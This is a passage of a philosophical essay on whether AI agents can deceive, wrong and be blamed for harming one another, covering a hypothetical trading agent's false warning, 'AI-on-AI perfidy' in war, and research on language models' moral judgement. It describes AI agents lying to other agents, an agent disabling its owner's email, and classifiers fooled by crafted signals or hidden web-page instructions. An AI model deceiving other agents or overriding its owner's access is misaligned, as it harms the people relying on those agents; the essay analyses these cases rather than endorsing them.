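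Clarke's ruling left open whether a bot can be deceived. She distinguished the case from "spoofing", in which traders create a false appearance of supply or demand by placing orders they intend to cancel. Spoofing can count as misrepresentation because it happens on regulated markets whose rules forbid it, and Ethereum had no comparable terms of use. Many of the orders that spoofers hope to influence presumably come from software, but she did not treat that as an obstacle to calling spoofing misrepresentation. She also said, in a passage quoted by Protos' *Code is Law*, that she was not deciding whether the brothers' behaviour was "right or moral", or whether it broke laws they had not been charged under.

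The bots' owners are not very sympathetic victims, since their programs were about to overcharge whoever had placed the bait. BTC-Echo's *25 Millionen erbeutet* quotes Clarke as saying that no trader who puts a transaction in the public queue would agree to be sandwiched. Placing bait for such a bot resembles leaving a pawn undefended in chess, because you haven't told your opponent anything, even if he draws the wrong conclusion.

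A's message to B is a much more straightforward lie. Like the begging agents in Emergence AI's towns, A made a false statement of fact, and B moved its credits because of it. If the exchange's terms forbid false statements, the message resembles spoofing even more closely. If a person at A's firm had written the message, a fraud prosecutor would have an easier case than Clarke's prosecutors had, even though only a machine read it.

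### The false medical convoy

Fraud law mostly concerns lies, but the law of war also has a rule about betrayal, which it calls perfidy. In the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei imagine a surveillance system that detects a convoy on a contested road. The vehicles broadcast recognised humanitarian codes, move as medical evacuations usually do and match entries in a register of protected vehicles. The system classifies the convoy as medical and recommends holding fire, and a second system, which controls the weapons, accepts the classification. The convoy, which has no people in it, then releases armed drones that cause casualties among the defenders.

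No human being was fooled by a white flag or a red cross. Whether this was perfidy depends on Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It has four elements:

- The attacker invites the confidence of an adversary.
- This leads the adversary to believe that the law of war entitles him to protection, or obliges him to give it.
- The attacker intends to betray that confidence.
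- The attacker kills, injures or captures an adversary by doing so.

A standard example is feigning surrender to shoot at the soldiers who come to accept it. Ordinary tricks that confuse the enemy are lawful. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol and dispute how far the last element reaches.

The requirement of belief makes it hard to apply the rule against perfidy to machines. Velenczei's earlier article, *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, argued that perfidy requires someone capable of subjective reliance, and that AI systems are not. On that view, a trick that exploits only a machine may fall outside Article 37, even if many people die as a result. The article also mentioned an emerging debate about whether the law should treat a machine's functional decisions as a kind of belief.

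White, Kwik and Velenczei take that side of the debate in their 2026 article. They concede that a fooled system neither believes nor trusts, but they argue that reliance should be understood by its function. If a signal of protected status leads a system to hold back an otherwise lawful attack, the system has relied on the signal in the relevant sense. They think this fits the purpose of the rule, which is to keep signals of protection usable, not to protect anyone's feelings of trust.

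A pilot who drops flares to draw off a heat-seeking missile also gets an enemy machine to act on a false signal. Nobody calls that perfidy, and the argument here does not imply that it is, because a flare does not imitate anything the law protects. The missile turns away because the flare is hotter than the aircraft, whereas the convoy's attackers succeed because the other side's system applies a legal rule that the wounded must be spared. The missile and the surveillance system may be equally mindless, so the difference has to lie in the signal and the rule behind it.

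### Punished for obeying

Most of the case for the functional reading rests on what White, Kwik and Velenczei call a compliance paradox. Suppose an army can choose between a targeting system that holds fire whenever a vehicle broadcasts medical codes and one that ignores the codes. Only the first is vulnerable to the false convoy, because it complies with the law. If the trick were legal, a commander who wanted to keep his soldiers alive would have a reason to buy the second system or to make the first less likely to hold fire, which would put real ambulances in more danger.

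Human soldiers face a version of the same problem, which is why the rule against perfidy exists, but software makes it worse in some ways. A machine feels no pity for a wounded man, so an attacker can't exploit that, but it applies its rules consistently, so an attacker can probe it until a signal works. The attacker can then use that signal against every system running the same model, and can send it from a whole fleet of vehicles at once, whereas human treachery has usually needed a willing human each time.

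The signal need not be one that a person would recognise. An attacker might broadcast what sounds like random noise but is a pattern the enemy's classifier has learned to associate with medical convoys. It is debatable whether he has "invited confidence" in anything by sending noise. White, Kwik and Velenczei argue that he has if he designed the noise to make the system treat his vehicles as protected and then exploited the result. This seems right for noise that a machine takes for an ambulance. But the case then depends heavily on his intent, and a state could claim that its system had found the noise by chance during training. Checking that claim would probably require access to the system and knowledge of how its designers built it.

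Their definition of AI-on-AI perfidy is deliberately narrow for this reason. One system must simulate a protected signal in a way that targets how the other system recognises such signals, the other system must respond by complying with the law, and the attacker must exploit that compliance to harm human beings. The intent must belong to the people who design, deploy or direct the deceiving system. The definition would not apply if a learning system discovered the trick by itself and no one foresaw it.

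Kwik had considered that possibility six months earlier with Adriaan Wiese, in the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025). They describe an agent whose task is to minimise successful attacks on a military network. It might notice that attackers rarely target Red Cross systems and, without being told to, disguise its own network as one. Article 37 probably wouldn't cover the disguise, since a purely defensive trick harms nobody and no person intended it. But Article 38 forbids the misuse of protected emblems without requiring intent or a successful deception. Kwik and Wiese conclude that it makes no legal difference whether the disguise fools a person, a machine or nobody. It remains unclear whether a fake domain name or a string of metadata counts as an emblem.

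### Whose confidence?

Suppose the false convoy attacks a depot that machines defend, and destroys forty of them without hurting anyone. The defending system relied on the signal and the attackers exploited that reliance, just as before. But by White, Kwik and Velenczei's definition this is no longer AI-on-AI perfidy, because no human was harmed. So the functional reading does not make the machine a victim. If it did, the absence of human casualties would not have changed the result. The article treats automated systems that stand in for human decisions as extensions of those decisions, which is roughly how Seymour saw Renault's computer.

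The functional reading is therefore a way to identify when a deception has passed through a machine, but the complaint belongs to people, some of whom were nowhere near the machine. The defenders who died have the most obvious grievance, but the attack also wrongs the wounded in the next real convoy, because a more suspicious system may refuse to spare them. Similarly, if A's false warnings taught every agent on the exchange to ignore messages about frozen accounts, an honest warning would no longer work, and firms that had never dealt with A would be harmed.

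For B itself to be a victim of the lie, it would need, besides reliance in this functional sense, interests or some authority of its own and a claim to honesty from A in that setting. Even a human with a full set of beliefs has no claim to honesty from the other players in a poker game.

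## How could anyone know what a machine would judge to be wrong?

Poker players can tell you which lies their game allows, because they share a view of what counts as cheating. If A and B had a view about what traders owe one another, it might be very different from ours, and we would need a way to find out what it was.

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin wrote that if people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. He still expected such creatures to have a sense of right and wrong, but they would approve of different things than we do, much as different animals find different things beautiful.

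The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee would want a milder way to control the population. Darwin doubted it, since many human societies had used infanticide for the same purpose. If Darwin was right, we could infer little about what A thinks is wrong from its intelligence, whereas if Sidgwick was right, a clever enough machine might come to agree with us whatever its upbringing.

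### What a conscience needs

Darwin's account of conscience starts from the social instincts, which lead an animal to enjoy the company of its fellows and feel some sympathy for them, but only within its own group. As its memory improves, the animal can look back on times when a brief urge, such as hunger, overcame those instincts. The social instincts remain after the hunger has passed, so the animal regrets what it did. Once the animals have language, the group can express how its members ought to behave, and habit strengthens their obedience. Worker bees kill their brothers, so a worker bee with a conscience would presumably feel guilty about sparing one.

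A trading agent has language and can have a long memory, but it is much less clear that it has sympathy or regret. A could keep an accurate record of having cheated B and consult it only to see whether the trick was profitable. Campedelli mentions the absence of guilt and empathy as one reason theories of how people learn crime from their companions may not apply to machines. On Darwin's account, a machine without these feelings would have no conscience at all, rather than an odd one. But a machine like one of Chalmers's Vulcans could still think it had done wrong without feeling remorse.

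### Could we recognise a strange morality?

The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave a reason to doubt that we could discover a morality completely unlike ours. He asked how we could come to understand a speaker when we knew neither his language nor his beliefs. If a man makes the same remark whenever it rains, we can guess that he is talking about the rain, but only if we assume that he has noticed it and means to tell the truth. Without such assumptions his words could mean almost anything, because for any translation we could invent a false belief to explain why he said it. So an interpreter has to start by assuming that the speaker is right about most things, judged by what the interpreter himself believes. In *Mental Events* (1970) Davidson applied this to values too, writing that we try to find the speaker "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". We can still discover that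 he is mistaken about some things or has some odd values, but only if we agree with him about most others.

Suppose explorers found Darwin's bees and noticed that the workers had a special word for killing their brothers. To translate it as "duty" rather than "sport" or "chore", the explorers would have to find that the bees felt bad when they failed to kill, criticised others who shirked, and gave reasons for the killing. The explorers would then already agree with the bees about a good deal. Davidson's argument therefore limits how strange the bees can be, but doesn't rule them out. Darwin made a related point in reply to the writer Frances Power Cobbe, who complained that he had reversed the principles of social duty. He said that the bees' instincts had developed for the good of their community, which is a reason we can understand.

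The two approaches differ over machines, because a language model agrees with us in words before anyone has begun to interpret it. If we ask A whether it is wrong to trick another trader out of its credits, it will probably say yes and give fluent reasons. A hasty follower of Davidson might conclude that A shares our values. Darwin would ask how A was reared. Its training was nothing like a human childhood. A learned to predict text, and further training then rewarded some of its outputs over others. If it has been trading for long, it may also have learned that false warnings are profitable.

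In Turing's test, a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by exchanging typed messages. Davidson himself argued in an essay on the test that typed answers are not enough, because an interpreter also has to see how the words connect with things in the world. In A's case, that would include what it does to B. If A calls fraud wrong but commits it whenever it stands to gain, we could not tell from its words alone whether A is a hypocrite, is weak-willed, or uses "wrong" to mean only "what people object to".

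If agents had developed their own signals, we would have no ready-made agreement with them to start from, and we might find no signal that worked anything like "wrong". A follower of Davidson would then see no sense in supposing that they had a hidden morality. That conclusion may be too hasty, because a bee that couldn't find its own duties in our language might conclude by the same reasoning that we had no morality.

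### Will machines simply copy us?

Campedelli asks whether machines will merely mimic people. If they do, criminologists can predict their behaviour from experience with human offenders, even if nobody can see the machines' motives. Mimicry is a reasonable assumption, because language models learned from enormous quantities of human writing. But that writing includes both sermons against theft and stories told by thieves, and a perfect mimic could reproduce either. The same machine might imitate a judge when we question it and a swindler when it trades, so we would have to know whom it was imitating at the time.

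Campedelli also thinks the resemblance may fade. Developers are running short of good, publicly available human text and increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. In his mathematical illustration of this feedback loop, each generation learns partly from the output of the last, so any departure from human habits can carry over and grow. Without enough human text in the training data, the models' behaviour moves steadily away from ours. Groups of such agents could develop habits that make sense among themselves but look foreign to us, roughly as those of Darwin's bees would.

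This illustrates how a machine's moral views could change, but it isn't evidence that any have. Researchers who study the same loop, in which models learn from text written by earlier models, have described "model collapse", where performance gets worse with each generation. A collapsed model would be more likely to write nonsense than to develop a new ethics. Developers can also filter the synthetic text or keep mixing in human text. Trial and error may produce a strange morality faster, because an agent that learns from its profits is rewarded for every successful fraud.

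### Asking about dilemmas

The simplest way to find out what a machine would judge to be wrong is to ask it. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, put 22 dilemmas to several language models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models chose more altruistically than the people did. In dilemmas where breaking a moral rule would have led to a better overall result, the models leaned more strongly than the people towards doing nothing, a tendency psychologists call omission bias.

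In a second experiment, with 474 people, most of the models tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question, while the human participants did not. A model with this bias may say no when asked whether to report a colleague, and no again when asked whether to keep quiet. A preference for inaction could be a moral view, even if a poor one, but nobody could sensibly hold that you should neither report your colleague nor keep quiet.

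Cheung and her co-authors then compared models with and without fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. They concluded that both biases probably came from that training, so the models' answers may strongly reflect a company's idea of a cautious assistant. Yet models without such training might show little moral judgement worth testing. In Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, a researcher recalls that early systems did so badly on moral questions that the work seemed hopeless until developers began training models to follow instructions.

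The format of the question also matters. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service, researchers found that models sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or asked for a brief reply. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* also calls the models' moral decisions brittle and inconsistent. It uses dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail.

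People are inconsistent too, and a change of wording can change a poll's result, so some inconsistency is compatible with having a moral view. But a complete reversal is as hard to interpret as the unstable preferences that *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* reports.

### Making models choose

Asking a model to choose between outcomes avoids the problem of what it means by "wrong". Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave models pairs of outcomes and asked which they preferred, repeating the questions and swapping the order of the outcomes. They then looked for a single scale of value that explained the choices. A model whose preferences fit such a scale should usually prefer X to Z if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z. Larger models' preferences fitted a scale better than smaller models' did. The scale also shows how much of one thing a model would give up for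 another. By this measure, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued the wellbeing of other AIs above that of certain humans.

This is unusually direct evidence about how a model ranks other machines, although GPT-4o gave up nothing when it chose. The ranking doesn't by itself show what the model would judge to be wrong. You may value a painting above a stranger's bicycle without believing that anyone can wrong a painting. Similarly, A might place a high value on B's wellbeing and still see nothing wrong in cheating B, or it could think fraud wrong without caring about B.

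There are doubts about the method too. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examined attempts to measure which culture's values a model shares. Small changes in how the questions were presented could change the results a great deal, and a model's closeness to a culture on some issues did not reliably predict its closeness on others. The paper warned that narrow experiments and selective evidence can give a misleading picture of a model's values.

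Forced choices add to this danger. Someone who thinks two lives matter equally but has to pick one may take whichever comes first. Swapping the order of the options corrects for that habit, but it still doesn't let the person answer "neither".

Mazeika and colleagues could reply that if the answers were just noise, the scale would not be more orderly in larger models. That is a good argument against randomness, but a different way of asking might produce a different scale that is just as orderly. We would then have to decide which scale, if either, was the model's own.

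### Telling judgment from imitation

Even if a model's answers were perfectly stable, they could be recitation. The philosopher Joshua May distinguishes moral performance, giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, giving them for the reasons that make them appropriate. A student who has memorised the answer key can do well on an exam without understanding the subject. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers and Manzini, with May and others, call the corresponding difficulty with language models the "facsimile problem". The models have been trained on most of the famous dilemmas and what philosophers wrote about them.

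One proposal is to test models with questions they cannot have seen, such as one involving artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. Researchers would then change one detail at a time. Some changes should affect a competent judge's answer. Lying to your husband is usually wrong, for example, but not if you are hiding his surprise party. Other changes, such as the day of the week, should make no difference. The researchers would also vary the wording and format to catch models that are only guessing which answer we want.

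In a similar study, *Discerning What Matters* (2026), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues scored models on several skills, such as noticing which features of a case matter morally and recognising when important information is missing. On standard examples the models did better than people without philosophical training. But when the researchers wrote new cases that buried the important details among irrelevant ones, several models did significantly worse than people. Whoever writes a standard dilemma has already removed everything that doesn't matter, which is often the hardest part of judging a case. B, by contrast, would receive A's false warning among a day's messages about prices and deliveries.

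The models in that experiment are now old, so it is more useful as a guide to testing newer systems than as a prediction of how they would do. Few researchers had tested models this way. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers and found that they mainly checked whether models reached the same verdicts as people. Such a test would fail a model for disagreeing with people even if its judgment was better than theirs.

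Researchers also mean different things by competence. Kilov and colleagues define it as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, which a machine might do without understanding them, whereas May requires sensitivity to the right reasons. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* notes that each benchmark uses its own definition and that their results lead to different conclusions about what models can do.

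Asking people to judge a machine's answers doesn't help much. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, people rated a model's explanations of why certain acts were wrong more highly than explanations written by humans, although they could often tell which were which. They were judging the quality of the prose and the reasons, and a writer can argue well for a view without believing it. May does not think current systems are morally competent, but he thinks future ones might be.

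### When the victim is a machine

Most of these questions are about harm to people. To find out how a model judges one machine cheating another, we could adapt the method in the *Nature* paper, starting with A's fraud on B. We could then vary whether B is conscious or a mere tool, whether its owner agreed to the deception, and whether market rules allow bluffing. A competent judge's verdict should depend on most of these details, but not on B's name.

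It would be especially interesting to vary whether B runs on the same model as the one answering. Darwin thought that social animals extend their sympathy only to their own group, and a model that condemned fraud against its own copies but not fraud against a competitor's agents would have a similar limit. We could then make the offender human and the victim a machine, or the reverse, to see whether the model disapproved of fraud in general or only of harm to people.

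An agent would still give up nothing by answering. A better test would let it gain by deceiving another agent, with no rule against it and no sign that anyone was watching. If it refused in many differently worded versions of the situation, and also objected when it saw one stranger deceive another, we would have some reason to think that it judged deception to be wrong. This would not be conclusive, because training can instil a habit of honesty without any judgment behind it. A diary is even weaker evidence, and Mira gave up nothing by writing an explanation of its vote.

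Training can also bias a model's opinions about machine victims in particular. Its training data includes a great deal of science fiction about mistreated robots, which may lead it to call the erasure of B an outrage. Its developer may have trained it in how to discuss its own moral status, which may lead it to call the erasure harmless.

### The developers' rules

Some developers have published how they want their models to behave. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, Claude should treat instructions from AI agents it isn't working for as information, not orders. It should be courteous to these agents as long as they are courteous too, and may be suspicious of those that show ill intent. It should apply the same core values to AI systems as to humans in the same roles, while allowing for relevant differences. In a negotiation, it should be honest and considerate towards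 the other side without representing that side's interests.

An agent that followed these rules would not have sent A's message. OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, covers the messages an agent receives. By default, it gives no authority to instructions in quoted text or tool output. This helps protect B's firm if another agent tries to give B orders, but it isn't a duty B owes to that agent. It also might not have saved B, which may have moved its credits because it believed the warning, not because it thought A was in charge.

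Obeying such a rule doesn't show that a model has made a judgment. A cashier may refuse to sell you beer before noon because the law forbids it, even if he thinks the law is silly. Psychologists distinguish following a rule from judging an act to be wrong by asking whether the act would still be wrong if someone in authority permitted it. Children tend to say that a teacher could allow talking in class but could not make it all right to hit another child. We could ask A whether lying to B would still be wrong if the exchange and A's developer both allowed it. A's training data may include this test too, so we would need a version that isn't in the data.

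A rule learned from others can still become one's own judgment, since we learned most of our morals that way. We usually credit a child with a judgment once she applies what she learned to new cases and starts to argue with her parents about it. With a commercial model, arguing is harder to use as evidence. *Governing AI through character*, a study of Anthropic's public texts, finds that Claude's prescribed discretion can include disagreeing openly or refusing a harmful request, while other kinds of disagreement count as misalignment. The company's own judgments often enter earlier, through its choice of principles, prompts and labels. If training removes the objections that a developer dislikes, the remaining ones are weak evidence of what the model would otherwise have objected to.

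Publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that machines will obey it either. Claude's agents in Emergence AI's town lied to each other about being penniless, despite what Anthropic has written about honesty.

### Whose standard?

Even if we got past these difficulties and learned that A sees nothing wrong in emptying B's account, as Darwin's bees see nothing wrong in killing their brothers, we would still have to decide whether A had wronged B.

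Thompson's argument in *What is it to Wrong Someone?* (2004) implies that one machine may not have wronged another. If A owes B a duty, B's claim on A is that same duty described from B's side. Thompson thinks that such duties and claims exist only under a shared "order of right", such as a legal system, a code of manners or the rules of chess. Those who belong to the order must typically be able to understand both sides, so that one can think "I owe you the truth" and the other "you owe me the truth". The two thoughts must also match for a reason, not by accident.

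Thompson illustrates this with two peoples, the Lombards and the Schlombards, who live on opposite sides of the Alps and have never heard of each other. By coincidence, they speak identical languages and have identical laws of contract. A Lombard and a Schlombard meet on a mountain pass, go through the usual ceremony and shake hands. Each believes he has made a contract, but Thompson says there is none, because one man has in mind a duty under Lombard law and the other a claim under Schlombard law, and these are separate sets of rules even though their content is the same.

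A rule can also protect outsiders without giving them grounds to complain when someone breaks it. If God commanded the Hebrews not to kill any reasoning creature, the commandment would protect a visiting Martian, but only in the way conservation law protects a rare bird. A Hebrew who killed the Martian would break the commandment without, on this view, wronging the Martian. Claude's rule about courtesy to other agents may work in the same way. Anthropic addressed it to Claude, and the rule applies whether or not B could ever understand that Claude owes B courtesy.

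The central question is then what could bring two strangers under the same moral order. Thompson considers answers from Hume, Aristotle and Kant, and finds serious problems with each.

For Hume, justice rests on a shared custom. This is the most promising answer for machines, because a being can take part in one custom and not in another. In Thompson's imaginary Roman Empire, a slave with no legal rights can still have claims against his master when they play chess, and a company can be a party to a lawsuit. If the agents on an exchange generally understood its rules, they might be able to wrong one another as traders, regardless of their status outside it.

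They might even belong to our moral order. Language models got their moral vocabulary from us, so they are more like foreigners who learned the law from Lombard books than like the Schlombards, who arrived at Lombard law by coincidence. It is debatable whether training on text counts as being brought up in a custom, and a model that only reproduced our phrases would not qualify. Thompson also finds Hume's answer morally intolerable, because it would allow a well-meaning imperialist to kill a few outsiders to bring better customs to the rest, without wronging any of them.

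An Aristotelian would say that justice belongs to the human form of life. This explains how Stalin could wrong the blind minstrels of Ukraine, whom he is said to have had shot, whatever Soviet law and custom allowed. But it leaves out Martians, and presumably machines. Copies of one model share an origin, much as members of a species do, so we could imagine a system of justice that held only among them. An act by one machine against another could then be a wrong if both ran from the same weights, but not if rival companies had trained them. It is hard to see why the machine that was harmed should care about the difference.

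Kant's answer covers every being that reasons about what to do, which might include A and B. Thompson objects that we would then have to believe that one moral law is latent in every such being in the universe, including those that show no sign of it. If we don't believe that, we are back to separate laws that happen to have the same content.

Thompson leaves this as an unsolved puzzle. Stroud, in *Relational Wrongs and the Demands of Justice*, finds that the theoretical grounds for saying that an act wronged someone, rather than was merely wrong, "remain obscure" in Thompson's account. One might also reject Thompson's starting point. He accepts that we can wrong a baby who understands nothing about rights, since babies belong to a kind that usually comes to understand them. Dogs don't belong to such a kind, so his argument seems to imply that torturing a dog is wrong but doesn't wrong the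 dog. Many people would reject the argument rather than accept that conclusion, and if B could suffer, they could reject it for the same reason in B's case.

A moral realist believes that some acts are wrong whatever anyone thinks about them, and that one moral order applies to everyone. On this view, the bees are mistaken in thinking they should kill their brothers, and Sidgwick's superior bee is the one that realises this. Likewise, if fraud wrongs its victims, then A wronged B, even if neither machine could ever think so.

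Realists must explain how we know that our own consciences are not mistaken, as the bees' would be. If Darwin was right, our consciences grew out of social instincts that helped our ancestors live in groups, and those instincts would have helped whether or not they led us to the moral truth. The philosopher Sharon Street developed this into a well-known objection to realism in 2006.

If minds with a completely different history from ours also concluded that fraud is wrong, the realist could say that the idea isn't just a by-product of how apes evolved. Agreement from present language models isn't independent evidence for this, because they got the idea from our books. A machine that had never read anything of ours would provide better evidence, but we would first have to interpret its signals, and Davidson would have us do that by assuming that it mostly agreed with us.

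## Can a machine be morally responsible for what it does to another?

Even if A's fraud wronged B, A may not be to blame for it. We don't blame a two-year-old who bites another child, or a sleepwalker who smashes plates, as we would blame an ordinary adult. Philosophers have tried to identify the conditions for blame that the toddler and the sleepwalker fail to meet. They had human beings in mind, but A seems to meet some of these conditions fairly easily.

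### Control, knowledge and reasons

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, lists three conditions for moral responsibility. The person must control the action, which means choosing it freely, without coercion or manipulation. They must also intend it, so spilling coffee because someone bumped into you doesn't count. And they must know what the action will cause and that the result is harmful.

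The address A gave B was A's own, so its aim is clear enough, and it is hard to explain the message as an innocent error of the kind language models often make. A had received no notice of a freeze, and it had the information to work out where the credits would go. If asked, it could probably explain why losing them would be bad for B's firm. Whether this amounts to knowledge depends on how much we require beyond having information and using it.

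Control depends on how A came to send the message. If a rival firm hid instructions in a web page and A followed them, A would resemble someone acting under hypnosis, and we would blame the rival. If A's own firm ordered the fraud, A is more like an employee, who usually remains responsible because he could have refused, though whether A could have refused is an open question. But if the firm only told A to acquire credits cheaply, and A discovered for itself that false warnings work, nobody else chose the fraud, so A is the best candidate for having controlled it.

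Chance makes A's responsibility harder to judge. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so if we restored A to the moment before the message and ran it a hundred times, it might send the false warning in only seven runs. The lie then looks more like a slip than a decision, though we would blame a shopkeeper who cheated one customer in fourteen.

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that moral responsibility requires control, which they explain as responsiveness to reasons. Roughly, an agent has this control if it can recognise reasons for and against an action and would sometimes act on different ones. We can only guess how a human fraudster would have acted if the facts had been different, but we could restore A to its earlier state, change one fact at a time and see what it does. If A stops lying only when the exchange is monitoring messages, it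 responds to the risk of getting caught. If it also stops when it learns that B's credits pay for a hospital's computing, it may be responding to a moral reason, and Fischer and Ravizza require some responsiveness to moral reasons.

An agent that people can talk into things doesn't necessarily pass this test, because a responsible agent has to respond to how good the reasons are as well as how hard people press them. Ash, the agent that disabled its own email program to protect a stranger's secret, responded to what the stranger told it, but the secret was a poor reason to cut off its owner's use of the account.

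### Moral agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders, whose account of artificial evil needs no mind behind the damage, applied the same approach to the agents that cause it. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) they argue that a moral agent need not have free will, mental states or responsibility. It needs only three properties:

- Interactivity: it changes its state in response to a stimulus.
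- Autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which it changes its state.

Whether something has these properties depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features we choose to observe. In 1961 the computer scientist Donald Michie described a machine made of matchboxes that learned to play noughts and crosses. Each box stood for a position and held coloured beads for the possible moves. The operator drew a bead at random to choose a move, then added beads after a win and removed them after a loss. The machine's way of playing doesn't change within a single game, but it adapts over a long tournament. If we count the procedure for adding and removing beads as part of the machine's rules, however, those rules never change, and we no longer observe the machine adapting.

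Other traders see A as an agent that learned over several weeks to send false warnings. An engineer with access to its weights and whole memory sees one fixed calculation repeated on different inputs. Floridi and Sanders would say that A is an agent at the traders' level and may not be one at the engineer's. They don't regard either description as the only correct one.

They judge whether such an agent is good or evil by setting a threshold on the features we observe. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. For instance, the exchange could decide that an agent may not obtain credits by making false statements, which would make A evil. The threshold works well as a rule for an exchange, but it is very harsh as a moral verdict. Most of us have told at least one lie and would prefer a more forgiving standard.

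Floridi and Sanders accept that mindless agents can't be responsible, since responsibility requires the right intentional states. But they call an agent "accountable" for a good or evil action if it is the source of the action. This is much weaker than being open to demands to answer for an action or repair the harm it did. In an autoimmune disease, the body's defences adapt and then attack its own tissue, so they are the source of the damage, but nobody demands that they answer for it or repair it.

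Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, objects that we can't identify something as a moral agent and leave its responsibility for later, because being a moral agent just means being responsible for what one does. Floridi and Sanders could answer that their category is useful anyway, because the exchange needs to know which agent is sending the false warnings. The exchange does need to know this, but it would trace a faulty cable in the same way. Calling A evil helps B with a complaint only if it adds something to identifying A as the source.

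### Whose intentions?

Deborah Johnson, an American philosopher of technology, argued in 2006 that computer systems are moral entities but not moral agents. She did not think they were morally neutral, like rocks, because people design them for a purpose and users add purposes of their own. A system's behaviour therefore reflects human intentions, but the system has no intentions of its own to act on. A landmine may kill someone years after it was laid, and we blame the people who made and laid it.

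This fits A well if its firm built it to swindle, but less well if A learned the fraud by trial and error, because then nobody intended it. Johnson could say that the firm intended A to make money and chose a method of learning that rewarded profit however A obtained it. That makes the firm reckless, which is a good reason to blame it. But the particular plan, with its false warning and convenient address, didn't come from the firm's intentions.

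*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) used Floridi and Sanders's levels of abstraction to argue against them. To a user, a program may seem to decide for itself. Its designer sees a table that fixes how it responds, and if the program cannot modify that table, it is not a moral agent and the designer is fully responsible. The paper also discusses whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible. A falls between these two cases. Its weights stay fixed while it trades, but its memory changes. Nobody wrote the weights by hand, and nobody could tell by inspecting them what A would do that afternoon.

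Courtenage has a different reason for letting machines off. Designers decide which beliefs and desires a machine's choices will rest on, much as a hypnotist might secretly plant a desire in someone. Manipulation of this kind excuses a person, so design excuses a machine. (Courtenage thinks companies escape the argument because they act through human members.)

But a man whose parents raised him to care only about money is still to blame for embezzling it. Courtenage allows that a sufficiently weak design might leave a machine free enough to be responsible. A's design seems to control its goal strongly, since its firm told it to get credits, and its choice of means more weakly. Its design would then excuse its greed more than its lies. But the greedy man can ask himself whether money is worth having, and A may be unable to question its goal in that way.

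Some critics worry less about fairness to the machine than about how blaming it would affect the people behind it. Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, argues that treating AI as a moral agent makes it easier for its creators to dodge responsibility, and Véliz warns that it would encourage reckless design. This is a good reason to be careful about what companies say after an accident, but it doesn't show that A is blameless, because blaming one party need not reduce the blame on others. If a businessman hires a thug to beat someone, both are guilty of the beating. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that there is an abundance of responsibility for the harm AI causes, contrary to the common fear that nobody will be responsible for it.

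### Moral zombies

So far A's inner life has hardly mattered. But Himma (2009), in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, argues that however sophisticated a being's calculations are, it is rational to praise or censure it only if it can have conscious states such as pride and shame.

But blame can do more than make someone feel ashamed. Blaming A could also warn other traders, confirm that the exchange disapproves of fraud, and lead A to act differently next time. Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, argue that blaming AI can serve many of the important functions of blaming people. Himma might answer that a response can be useful without being deserved, just as shouting at a dog may stop it chewing the sofa even though the dog isn't guilty.

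Véliz gives a fuller account of what an unfeeling machine would lack. Her moral zombies, like the zombies Chalmers describes, act as we do but feel nothing, not even guilt. Suppose a robot offers to carry a woman's heavy shopping. It doesn't know what it is like for arms to ache and doesn't want to relieve hers, so it responds to her struggle as an instruction rather than as a reason to help. Its "values" are at most items on a list, each with a number for its importance. Véliz concludes that the robot can't act for moral reasons, and so can't be a moral agent.

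Some of her supporting claims no longer fit current language models well. She writes that one can't persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and that a killer robot could never become a pacifist. Current models change their answers when someone argues with them, and they refuse some tasks on moral grounds. But her main point doesn't depend on these claims, because a model could give every correct reason for refusing and still feel nothing.

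Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, replies with a thought experiment. A team of philosophers and engineers has to build a robot that is a moral agent, and can give it anything except consciousness. Semler argues that they could succeed, because none of four abilities that a moral agent needs requires consciousness:

1. Intentional action requires beliefs, desires and intentions, and we have many of these without feeling anything. You believe that Switzerland is a country even when you are thinking about lunch.
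2. Moral concepts can be possessed without the matching experience. An agent that has never felt pain can know that people want to avoid it, what it does to them and that causing it is bad.
3. An agent can respond to moral reasons if it notices what matters morally, counts it for or against an action, and would choose differently if the reasons changed.
4. Moral understanding involves explaining why an act is wrong and applying the explanation to new cases.

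Véliz accepts that we needn't have felt every kind of pain to understand it, but thinks we must have felt some. Semler answers that we understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus, although we can't imagine what being an octopus is like. This isn't a very good answer, because Véliz could say that we know from our own case that pain is bad and infer that the octopus feels something similar. Semler concedes that all the people in such examples are conscious and that no known being has moral understanding without consciousness.

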